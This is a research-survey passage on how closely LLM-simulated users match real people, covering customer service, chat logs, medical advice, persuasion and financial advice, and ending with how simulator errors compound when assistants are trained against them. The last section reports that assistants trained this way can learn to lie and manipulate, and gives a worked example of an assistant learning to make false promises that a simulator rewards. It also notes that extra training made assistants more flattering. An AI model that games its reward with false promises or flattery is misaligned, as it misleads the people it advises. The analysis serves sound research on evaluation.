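The comparison with people used 18 tasks, ranging from ones the assistant had always failed with a simulated customer to ones it had always completed. Its average success rate was 50% with the simulator, by design, and 45.2% with Americans. These averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The assistant succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had never completed in simulation, and with 39.0% on tasks it had completed 60% of the time. Across levels of difficulty, the gap between its success rates with the simulator and with people averaged 15.1 points.

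Some of that gap is probably luck. Each task's difficulty came from only five simulated runs, and a task that the assistant completes one time in five has a 33% chance of failing all five. The assistant would do better on such a task in a new test, even with the same simulator. This doesn't explain the differences between groups, which all drew on the same tasks and the same simulated results:

| Participants | Assistant's success rate, % | Calibration error, points |
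|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The assistant served AAVE speakers worse, but this did not show in a simulation that produced a single figure for all users. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, though only 22 AAVE speakers of that age took part. The differences in success rate between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

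Changing the simulator's prompt reduced the error for some groups and increased it for others. Telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the error for AAVE speakers by 4.9 points but increased it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4. Giving the simulated customer a typical local name and a home city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India, made almost no difference for Nigeria and increased it by 8.6 for Kenya.

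Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who had caused each failure. They blamed the assistant alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers, but for only 24.5% of those with people. Human customers usually caused the failure themselves, by misunderstanding something or doing only part of what the instructions required. So a developer working from the simulated failures would put more effort into fixing the assistant's own mistakes, although real users would benefit more from an assistant that notices misunderstandings.

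### What people do that simulated users don't

Participants in these studies knew that researchers would read their conversations, whereas chat logs show what people do when they have their own reasons for talking to an assistant.

For *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), Liu, Yun and colleagues selected about 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, including mental health, nutrition, finance and job applications. They had seven simulators attempt the same tasks and compared the results on eight dimensions: the user's intent, feedback, emotions, personal information, knowledge, message length, language and errors. They call the method realsim.

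Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2, prompted to act as "a human user", wrote 659, and UserLM-8b wrote 90. The prompted simulators also gave much more positive feedback and expressed more joy. They revealed more about their relationships and plans, so an assistant giving advice no longer has to ask for those details.

A more detailed persona made this worse. When Liu and colleagues replaced "a human user" with a description suited to the task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes, GPT-5.2's total rose to 2,102 words. The difference from real users in the personal information it revealed rose from 58.0 to 91.5, where 0 means no difference. Profiles helped in the study by Dou and colleagues, but those described how a real person had behaved, whereas here a model invented the persona from the task. The simulator seems to have treated every detail as something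 to mention.

UserLM-8b was the closest to real users overall, with a difference of 22.7 on personal information and 6.7 on feedback, compared with 27.5 on feedback for GPT-5.2. It had an advantage because it was trained on WildChat, the source of some of the real conversations. It still had trouble with individual domains. In conversations about job applications, for example, real users mentioned past clients and co-workers, but UserLM-8b did not. The simulators in general had the most trouble matching what users seemed to know in conversations about politics and general health, where real users' knowledge was richer and more specific.

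Liu and colleagues could learn little about impatience from the comparison, because they chose conversations in which the user had spent at least four turns on one task, and they didn't let the simulators stop before the fourth turn. The data therefore exclude users who quit after one disappointing answer.

Averages like these can also hide missing kinds of users. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 simulators for this, using 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. Their method has three steps:

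1. A language model describes the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how they make requests, respond to the assistant, give background and express themselves.
2. A program turns the descriptions into lists of numbers and sorts them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
3. The researchers compare the share of real and simulated conversations in each cluster.

A simulator can go wrong by leaving out behaviour common among real users or by adding behaviour rare among them. The main measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, rises with both errors and is 0 when the shares are identical for real and simulated users. People seem to find the clusters meaningful, because annotators who saw two descriptions from one cluster and one from another picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

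| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| HumanLM, opinion version | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b, mixed | 0.251 | 0.401 |

All the simulators differed greatly from real users, especially on writing tasks. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who reject a solution or ask for an alternative, but not those who are terse, businesslike and used to giving orders. It also added a lot of greetings, thanks and enthusiasm.

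Most of the simulators were also similar to each other, which weakens the common safeguard of testing an assistant with several of them. An assistant that does well with five simulated users from different companies may do so because all five are polite in the same way.

Mehri and colleagues tried to make use of the differences between simulators by choosing at random between two of them for each conversation. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 matched real users better than either did alone, in both writing and coding. Adding UserLM-8b to Gemini improved the match in writing but made it very slightly worse in coding. Mixing helps only when the simulators make different mistakes. Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 behave much alike, and mixing them gave a worse match than using Gemma alone.

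The gains were small, and mixing simulators can't make any single conversation more realistic. Combining a simulator that is always polite with one that is always blunt might produce the right share of each, but it wouldn't produce a nurse who is polite until the assistant asks about her savings a second time and then turns blunt.

### Why the same simulator gets such different marks

HumanLM ranked last of 31 in customer service but in the top three of 24 on coding. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 13 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash in customer service but had the lowest divergence on coding. UserLM-8b did poorly in customer service but was the closest to real users in the realsim comparison.

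The results differ partly because the tasks do. A τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions, while someone in the chat logs has only a general goal. A simulator that writes naturally but can't keep track of details will do badly at the first task and well at the second. The studies also use different measures, since one counts words and phrases and the other groups whole descriptions of behaviour. The overlap with WildChat probably helped UserLM-8b as well.

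Asking for personal advice resembles the chat logs in that nobody gives the nurse instructions, but it resembles τ-bench in that she has a complicated situation that has to stay the same throughout the conversation. A high score in either setting is therefore weak evidence that a simulator can play her.

### Conversations about personal matters

When the subject is sensitive, it isn't obvious what a simulated user should resemble. *VERA-MH* (2026), which tests the safety of chatbots in conversations about mental health, warns against relying on clinicians' ratings of how realistic its simulated users are. Clinicians probably know talk-therapy transcripts best, and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist. A clinician could therefore rate a simulated user as realistic because it talks like a therapy patient.

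In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing each simulated user with a particular person. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had taken part in a study of AI preferences two years earlier. Each person had four sets of conversations: one on any subject, one about something important to them, one about a controversial issue and one about their emotional wellbeing. In the last set, they could discuss their feelings, ask for advice on stress or describe a good experience.

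In each set, a person talked with four assistants side by side, without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model, and another had a description of the person in its prompt. The other two had additional training, one on the preferences of everyone in the earlier study and the other in a way that also adapted to the individual. GPT-4o then repeated the whole experiment, playing each participant based on their profile from the earlier study.

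The simulated participants broadly reproduced people's ranking of the four assistants. People preferred the two assistants with additional training, with surprisingly little difference between those two. This is a success, but ranking only four assistants is a weak test, because random guessing would pick the right top two one time in six.

The simulated participants did much worse on individual judgements. Kirk and colleagues compared the simulators' accuracy with people's self-consistency, meaning how well each person's judgements agree with one another. This is a fair standard because a simulator can't be expected to predict people better than they predict themselves. The simulators' accuracy was far below this standard, so human inconsistency can't fully explain their errors.

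The simulated users also talked about different subjects from the people they were playing, and they were much more like one another than real users are. The position of an answer on the screen influenced their choices more than it influenced people's. If the nurse had taken part, her simulated twin might well have talked about a different subject and still agreed with her about which assistant was best overall.

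The ranking itself may not show which assistant helps people most. The additional training made the assistants more flattering, more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and wordier. People rewarded these traits in the short term, and Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects. A simulated user that matched people's ratings perfectly would reward the same flattery.

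## Do simulated users take up advice as people do?

Simulated users usually don't take up advice as people do. In the few studies that compare them with people, they tend to respond to advice more readily and differ much less from one another. There is less evidence on this than on conversation, because researchers have to find out what real people did afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2024 or 2025.

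### Five steps from advice to benefit

The nurse has to get through five steps before the assistant's advice does her any good. She has to disclose the relevant facts, such as her two months of savings. Then she has to understand the advice, accept it and act on it. Finally, the action has to leave her better off. The chance that all five go well is a product:

**P(benefit) = P(disclose) × P(understand) × P(accept) × P(act) × P(better off)**

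Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps going well. The formula is a simplification, since an assistant can sometimes guess what a person leaves out, but it shows how errors accumulate. If a real person gets through each step 80% of the time, she benefits 33% of the time. If a simulated user gets through each step 95% of the time, it benefits 77% of the time, even though each step is off by only 15 points.

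Simulations also tend to merge the steps. A simulated user has the whole scenario in its prompt, so it can disclose a fact as soon as the assistant asks. In hindsight simulation, choosing an option counts as carrying it out, but the real nurse could decide on Saturday to ask for a later start date and then lose her nerve on Monday.

### How far a person moves

Psychologists usually study acceptance by asking people a question, giving them advice and asking again. When the answers are numbers, they can calculate the weight on advice, which is the share of the distance from the first answer to the advised answer that the person moves:

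**weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)**

Suppose someone's first answer is 100, the advice is 200 and their final answer is 130. The weight they gave the advice is (130 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that, in earlier research on such tasks, people revised their estimates after advice but stuck too closely to their first answers.

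An average weight of 0.3 can describe different groups. Everybody might move 30% of the way, or 30% of people might adopt the advice and the rest ignore it. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, found that people first decide whether to use the advice and then how far to move. They gave more than 1,100 people tasks such as dating a painting or spotting sarcasm. In the four main experiments, people changed their answers in only 34% to 54.5% of cases. A simulated user that always moved 30% of the way could match the average without responding to advice the way almost any real person does.

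The measure doesn't fit yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to ask for a later start date. For those, researchers use the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines as how often people drop their first answer for the advised one. Neither number depends on whether the advice was good. If the advice matches the person's first answer, the weight is zero divided by zero, so it can't show whether the advice had any effect.

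### Ten medical scenarios

The most detailed comparison of people and simulated users taking advice is medical. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in everyday scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that led to their choice. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

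The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each consulted a different assistant, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the web). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 responses.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with simulated patients. GPT-4o played all of them and was told to act as a patient without medical knowledge and not to add symptoms. It consulted each of the three assistants ten times about each scenario, for a total of 300 conversations. For comparison, the researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the assistants.

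| | Named a relevant condition, % | Chose the right level of care, % |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants alone, with the full scenario | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| Simulated patients with an assistant | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| People with an assistant | Below 34.5 in every group | Below 44.2 in every group |

People with an assistant were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with an assistant.

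The losses occurred at several steps. The assistants named a relevant condition almost every time when they had the full scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people. This was partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the person's first message left out necessary information in 16 of them. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

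The assistants contributed too. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o in very similar words, though only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told one of them to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A simulated patient whose prompt said the headache came on suddenly would probably have mentioned it.

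People also lost accuracy after the assistant had given the right answer. The assistant suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of its suggestions were correct. The conditions in people's final answers were correct 38.7% of the time, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. As a simulated user, GPT-4o has a big advantage in choosing among suggestions because it could identify the conditions from the scenario by itself. Telling it that it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge, though either the instruction or the conversation lowered its score well below what it achieved alone.

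The simulated patients identified the right level of care almost exactly as often as the assistants did alone. The researchers therefore learned little on this question about how assistants work with real people by adding simulated patients to the test.

The simulated patients also hardly varied. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did, so running ten was not much more informative than running one. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) reports a similar weakness in other models from the same period, which gave medically reasonable answers but lacked the natural variation of real patients.

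A simulation with the wrong average accuracy could still be useful if it identified the scenarios that people find difficult. Bean and colleagues tested this by comparing simulated and human accuracy across the ten scenarios, separately for each assistant. A regression coefficient of 1 means that people did ten points better, on average, when simulated patients did ten points better on a scenario, while 0 means no relationship.

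| Assistant | Level of care | Relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

Each coefficient is based on only ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide. The coefficients for level of care are also low partly because the simulated scores were so extreme. If simulated accuracy is always 0% or 100%, and human accuracy ranges from 20% to 70%, the coefficient can't exceed 0.5 even when the simulation correctly separates the easier scenarios from the harder ones. This doesn't explain the result for relevant conditions, where the simulated patients' results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

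Medical exam questions weren't a good substitute either. In several cases an assistant scored above 80% on questions about the conditions in a scenario, while people using it scored below 20%.

Bean and colleagues collected the human data between August and October 2024, and all three assistants date from that period. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better. Newer models might not simulate patients any better, because they have more medical knowledge that real patients often lack. The human participants also weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully or panic.

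### What people report and what they do

Personal advice seems to have a much higher uptake. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of people who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o later reported following its advice. That figure may be a poor target for a simulator, because 59.5% of the control group, who talked about their hobbies, also reported following the chatbot's advice. Discussing a personal problem added 16 points, and the rest of the 75.6% may reflect easy suggestions, things people would have done anyway or a tendency to say yes when a researcher asks.

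Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice, and the rate was also above 60% for high-stakes advice. People who discussed their careers followed advice less often than those who discussed their health (64.8% against 73.0%).

Yet the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over the control group. Self-reports can't show whether the advice didn't help, people overstated how far they had followed it, or one conversation was too little to change how they felt weeks later.

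Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) observed a decision directly in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without a discussion. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money. The final sample was 572 people, including those who gave the advice.

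| | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from GPT-5.5 | £25.8 | £21.9–£29.7 |
| Advice from a person | £28.3 | £24.5–£32.2 |
| No advice | £30.4 | £26.2–£34.5 |

The differences were small enough to be due to chance. But people rated the model's advice as much more convincing than other participants' advice, and the model as more rational and trustworthy. A simulated user that reproduced these ratings perfectly would mislead a developer about which adviser changes behaviour.

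This is partly because the model mostly agreed with people. It affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. The amounts it suggested averaged £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9. If someone wants to give £30 and the assistant says that £30 is a fine amount, she can follow the advice completely without changing anything. This is the zero-divided-by-zero case, in which uptake can be high even though the advice has no effect.

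An average can also stay the same because individual changes in opposite directions cancel out. A few participants changed their donation by more than £50 after the conversation, mostly downwards. But first preferences accounted for about 69% of the variation in final donations among people who got advice, so most ended up fairly close to where they had started.

Maier and colleagues also asked the model to make the decision as a participant. It gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 queries, more than three times the average donation of people who got no advice. They asked the model directly rather than in a simulated conversation, and a persona or a stated first preference might well have produced smaller donations. Still, a developer who let this model make the simulated user's decision would start with an extremely generous user.

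The model also recommended £97 every time the researchers queried it directly as an adviser. In conversation with people, it suggested much lower amounts because it adapted to what they wanted. A simulated user can therefore affect both the advice and the response to it. If the simulated user says it wants to give everything away, the assistant will probably agree, and the user will appear to have followed the advice completely.

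Maier and colleagues could see what people chose, but the decision concerned a prize that most of them would never win. Luettgau and colleagues asked about health, work and relationships, which matter far more to people but are hard for researchers to observe. A simulator that agrees with these self-reports may have learned how people answer surveys rather than what they do. The nurse, for example, might tell a researcher that she followed the advice when she had drafted the email about the start date but never sent it.

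Whether researchers find an effect also depends on what they measure. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with language models shifted people's stated opinions, even when the models had no instruction to persuade. This outcome differs from a charity donation in subject, and also because people can change an opinion in a survey without giving up any money.

### Predicting a shopper's next click

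Online shops record actions in much greater detail. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 31,865 shopping sessions from 3,526 Amazon customers. A model received the pages a customer had seen and their actions so far in the session, then had to predict the next action. This tests whether a model can predict what a particular person does next, though it doesn't test uptake of advice.

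The best prompted model, DeepSeek-R1, predicted 11.86% of the actions correctly. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on customers' actions got 17.26%. Both figures are low partly because the models had to name the exact link or type the exact search words. They also worked from a text version of the page, while the customers could see pictures of the products.

Predicting whether a session ends in a purchase is easier, since there are only two possible outcomes. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which is high only when a model finds most of the real purchases without predicting many false ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20.0%, and the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 33.9%. Only 14% of sessions in the full dataset ended in a purchase. If the proportion was the same in the test sessions, a program that always predicted a purchase would score about 24%, higher than DeepSeek-R1's score.

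The prompted models often kept shopping, or bought something, when the real customer had closed the window. They also rarely corrected a search. For example, one customer searched for "disney gift" and then for "disney gift card". The fine-tuned model predicted the second search, while Claude clicked on a product. Lu and colleagues suspect that models behave this way because developers train and test them on finishing tasks, which in a shop means buying something.

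The same habit would distort simulations of people receiving advice. Following the advice looks like finishing the task, so a simulated nurse may write the email about the start date just as a simulated shopper buys the gift card. Fine-tuning helped with the shoppers because the shop had recorded what people did, which chat logs do not. It also helped on a smaller set of sessions from 51 people, where the fine-tuned model predicted 35% of actions and the best prompted model, GPT-4.1, predicted 21%.

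*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) describes a study closer to advice. The researchers paired real customers of Amazon's shopping assistant with simulated twins and compared their purchases, behaviour and ratings. The twins resembled the customers in meaningful ways but also differed from them in important ways.

### A lifetime of perfect obedience

Some simulations don't predict uptake at all. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, studied what would happen to people who took a chatbot's advice on saving and investing every year of their adult lives. They asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and request advice, and kept the requests of 952. Then they simulated 1,000 lives from the age of 22, repeating the same steps each year:

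1. The simulation takes a request that a real person of similar age, income and employment status wrote, and replaces the numbers with those of the simulated person.
2. GPT-5.2 answers the request.
3. A smaller model turns the answer into exact amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. The simulated person does exactly that.
5. An economic model draws the year's events, such as a pay rise, a job loss or a fall in the stock market.

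In one example, a 26-year-old earns $68,810 and has $24,380 in savings. The advice is to build an emergency fund, invest 15% to 25% of income and set aside some money for fun. The smaller model turns this into a plan with $44,378 for spending, $5,400 for safe assets and $12,445 for a broad stock fund. A year later, the simulated person has followed this plan exactly.

In the simulation, nearly everyone advised by the chatbot has a buffer of more than $10,000 by age 30, and they retire at 65 with over $1 million on average. But this assumes that everyone follows the advice. Choukhmane and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their results as the effect of following the advice, "not of receiving it".

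Suppose the 26-year-old would normally save $5,000, is advised to save $17,845, and gives the advice a weight of 0.3. They would then save about $8,850. They might also follow only the part of the advice that interests them, and buy the stock fund without building up the emergency fund. If they then lost their job while the market was down, they would have to sell at a loss, and might have been better off without the advice.

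The study uses real people for the first step, disclosure. When they described their finances, 65% gave a specific number and only 34% mentioned an amount in dollars. What people wrote affected the simulated outcomes. Average wealth at 60 was 5.7% lower when the simulation used requests from people who had never asked an AI for financial advice than when it used requests from people who had. The study therefore has good evidence on disclosure but assumes the next three steps. Even understanding is left to a model, which converts "15% to 25%" into a single amount with little variation, whereas two people who read the same sentence might come up with very different amounts.

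Choukhmane and colleagues call it an open question whether people act on such recommendations. They cite early evidence from Moss and others that investors do act on an AI adviser's recommendations, but that those who intervene more get worse returns for the risk they take.

### Simulated people are easier to persuade

The clearest direct comparison of how real and simulated users respond to persuasion is *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025). It compares attempts to persuade three groups of about 1,200 participants to behave in more environmentally friendly ways, such as using less disposable plastic. The first group were American adults, the second were language models given the traits of those adults, and the third were language models given invented traits. Each participant either read a fixed text or chatted with a chatbot for up to five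 rounds. Each text or chatbot used one of several strategies, such as appealing to morality or suggesting specific actions.

The real participants barely changed their position, while both simulated groups changed theirs significantly. Models given real people's traits were closer to the human results but still overstated the effect. A developer who tested such a chatbot only on simulated users would think it worked.

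Simulations also lack some of what makes people accept advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who were more confident in their first answer were harder to persuade. A history of helpful answers made an AI adviser more persuasive but had no such effect for human advisers, and the length of the conversation made no difference. A simulated user has a level of confidence only if the prompt or training supplies one, and it usually has no history with the assistant. Starting fresh each time is useful for testing, but a real user may remember that the assistant was right about her mortgage last year.

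People's use of advice also depends on who they think gave it. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave everyone the same advice but told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from people. Participants used the advice more often when they thought it came from an AI in tasks involving paintings, photos of cities and census data, but less often in a task involving sarcasm. This matched their beliefs about who was better at each task.

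Language models also favour some sources over others, though not necessarily the same ones as people do. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, had a GPT-4 model combine two predictions into one. It gave predictions labelled as human between 1.2 and 1.5 percentage points less weight than unlabelled ones, after allowing for earlier errors. This difference is small, and it can't be compared with a weight of 0.3 because their formula divides the weight between two advisers. When both sources had made similarly large errors, the model's stated trust in human and unlabelled predictions was about the same, but it gave the human ones less weight. Asking a simulated user how much it trusts the assistant may therefore be as unreliable as asking a person.

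### Users who are too sensible

A simulated user can also be wrong because it acts more sensibly than a person would. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with a large dataset of human decisions. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, simulated and predicted choices that were more rational than the ones people made.

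A simulated user that only compares averages would choose a 50% chance of £100 over a certain £45, because the gamble is worth £50 on average. Many real people would take the £45 instead.

Like the models, people tend to assume that others have good reasons for their choices, and the models' interpretations of those choices correlated highly with people's. That may be why simulated users seem believable. Readers find nothing odd in a simulated nurse who weighs up the advice and follows it, because they expect that of other people, even if they wouldn't do it themselves.

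Results for more recent models are mixed. In *Behavioral economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave many models experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on questions of preference, such as attitudes to risk, but the advanced models often gave the rational answer on questions of belief, such as judging how likely something is. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that groups of models were more cooperative and more uniform than human groups. Both studies tested how models answer for themselves, and a model that reasons well could in principle still predict someone who doesn't.

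A simulator with realistic preferences can still make a different decision from the nurse if its beliefs differ from hers. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the hospital will withdraw its offer if she asks for a later start date, but she feels the chance is more like 30%. A newer simulator might share her dislike of risk but judge the chance correctly, and so ask for the later date when she would not.

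The simulator will overstate uptake most for advice that is good but unpleasant to carry out. A rational user is more likely to follow advice the better it is, but real people's uptake also depends on whether a step is embarrassing, tedious or frightening.

### Wrong averages and wrong differences

A simulator can be wrong about the average uptake of advice, or about how uptake differs between pieces of advice. The second kind of error reversed the ranking in the example at the start, but the first can also be harmful.

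Suppose the assistant can advise the nurse to ask for a later start date, which would be very helpful but takes courage, or to list her monthly costs, which is less helpful but easy. One simulator multiplies both real uptake rates by 1.2, and another adds 20 percentage points to both:

| | Value if followed | Real uptake | Real expected value | Expected value, uptake × 1.2 | Expected value, uptake + 20 points |
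|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a later start date | 8 | 25% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| List monthly costs | 3 | 80% | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The first simulator keeps the advice in the right order, as the one with a proportional error did in the earlier example. The second gets the 55-point difference between the two uptake rates exactly right but still ranks the wrong advice first. Adding the same number of points to both rates raises the score most for the advice that is most valuable when taken, which favours ambitious advice that few people take. A simulator therefore has to get the ratio between the uptake rates right to rank advice correctly.

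Most of the evidence concerns averages. Doudkin and colleagues found that simulated users were persuaded more than people were, Lu and colleagues found that they made too many purchases, and the model in the donation study gave away three times as much as people did. These results don't show whether simulated users exaggerate people's responses by roughly a constant factor or a constant amount. Bean and colleagues examined differences between medical scenarios, but not between pieces of advice for the same problem. Their results are discouraging for naming conditions and somewhat better for choosing the level of care.

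Lu and colleagues make a similar distinction for online shops. They think simulated shoppers may already be useful for finding problems with a website, because that only requires plausible behaviour. They don't trust simulated shoppers to compare two versions of a page, because small errors in behaviour could reverse the result.

Differences in uptake can be small for advice too. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving GPT-4o access to people's personal details raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. A study needs about 1,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Simulated users would avoid the need to recruit so many people, but if personal details change their uptake by even five points more or less than they change people's, the error is larger than the effect, and running more conversations won't correct it.

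## What does an assistant learn from a flawed simulated user?

An assistant learns to do whatever its simulated user rewards, including what that user rewards by mistake. In some experiments, assistants have learned to lie and manipulate. But in the best-controlled comparison with real people, training with a role-playing simulator greatly raised the assistant's scores in simulation, while people liked it no better than before.

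A simulator's mistake that hardly matters in a test can become serious in training. If the simulator overrates a reply the assistant rarely gives, the average test score barely changes, because the assistant stays the same during the test and the reply stays rare. Training makes high-scoring replies more common, so the assistant gives the overrated reply more and more often.

Suppose an assistant usually gives the nurse careful advice, which is worth 0.6 to her and earns a reward of 0.6. In 2% of conversations, it promises her that the hospital will agree to a later start date. The simulated nurse is delighted and the reward is 0.9, but the promise is worth only 0.2 to the real nurse because the assistant can't keep it.

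| | Conversations with the promise | Average reward | Average real value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.606 | 0.592 | 0.014 |
| After training | 100% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The simulator treats each reply exactly as it did before training, yet the error in the average is 50 times as large.

### How errors add up over a conversation

Simulated users also make many small mistakes in how they respond, and these accumulate over a conversation. Their possible effect depends on the total variation between real and simulated responses, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose the assistant asks about savings. The real nurse answers 60% of the time, changes the subject 25% of the time and leaves 15% of the time. The simulated nurse does so 70%, 25% and 5% of the time. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, so the total variation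 is 0.1.

If the total variation is at most e at every turn, and the conversation earns a final reward between 0 and 1 after n turns, then:

**difference in expected reward between real and simulated users ≤ n × e**

With e = 0.1 and five turns, the expected reward can be wrong by as much as 0.5.

We can see why by comparing the same conversation with the real nurse and the simulated nurse side by side. A total variation of e means we can pair their responses so that they differ in at most a share e of cases. As long as the responses match, the assistant sees the same conversation, so nothing makes it act differently. The chance that the two conversations have diverged by turn n is at most n × e. The rewards are equal unless the conversations diverge, in which case they differ by at most 1.

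This bound is slightly too pessimistic, because it counts conversations that have already split as if they could split again. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) avoids the double counting by tracking how much the two sets of possibilities still overlap. This gives 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41 here, and the paper shows that a bound of this kind can't be improved. For example, if the real nurse always stays, the simulated one has a 10% chance of leaving at each turn, and the reward is 1 only when she stays for all five, the expected rewards are 1 and 0.59, a difference of 0.41. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from training simulators differently, since better mathematics won't shrink the gap.

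An early mistake does more damage when the assistant earns a reward at every turn, because it can affect all the later rewards. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the possible error in the total reward then grows with the square of the number of turns. With e = 0.1 and five rewards between 0 and 1, the total can be wrong by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 1.5 out of 5.

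A flawed simulator can do more harm in training than in evaluation, because training selects one assistant from many. The simulator might underrate the best assistant by 0.41 and overrate the selected one by 0.41, so the selected one could be as much as 0.82 worse than the best. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from choosing in a faulty simulation can be up to twice the error in evaluating a single assistant.

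### The conversations that count

The bound depends on e, which varies with the assistant. Researchers usually use logs of conversations with an older assistant to measure how well a simulator matches people. Suppose e is 0.02 on those logs, so the final reward after five turns can be wrong by at most 0.1. Training then produces an assistant that asks about money and family in every conversation, which the older assistant seldom did. If e is 0.3 in these new conversations, the bound is useless by the fifth turn.

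Wang and colleagues therefore define the simulator's error on the conversations the trained assistant has with real users. Nobody can know this error before training, because those conversations don't exist yet. Suh and colleagues describe the same danger for simulators fine-tuned on chat logs. As the assistant changes, it can lead the simulator into situations where the simulator responds unrealistically, and then learn to exploit those responses.

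The problem can be worse if a developer controls the simulator with a label for the whole conversation, such as "this user ends up frustrated". That outcome depended partly on the old assistant, so the label may make no sense with a new one. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) proves that the variance of the accumulated error then grows geometrically with each turn. In theory, choosing the user's state afresh at each turn avoids this. The intents that steer simulators such as UserLM-8b may have a mild form of the same problem, since a model writes them after reading the whole conversation.

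The bound is more useful when it is calculated from groups of responses that do the same thing, as in the example with the nurse, than from the exact text of the messages. Total variation treats a message with a missing comma as a completely different response, so using the text would put e close to 1 for almost any simulator. Grouping assumes, however, that differences within a group don't affect the rest of the conversation. The bound also describes the worst case. Many real differences will be harmless, and experiments are needed to find out how harmful the others are.

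### Users who approve of bad advice

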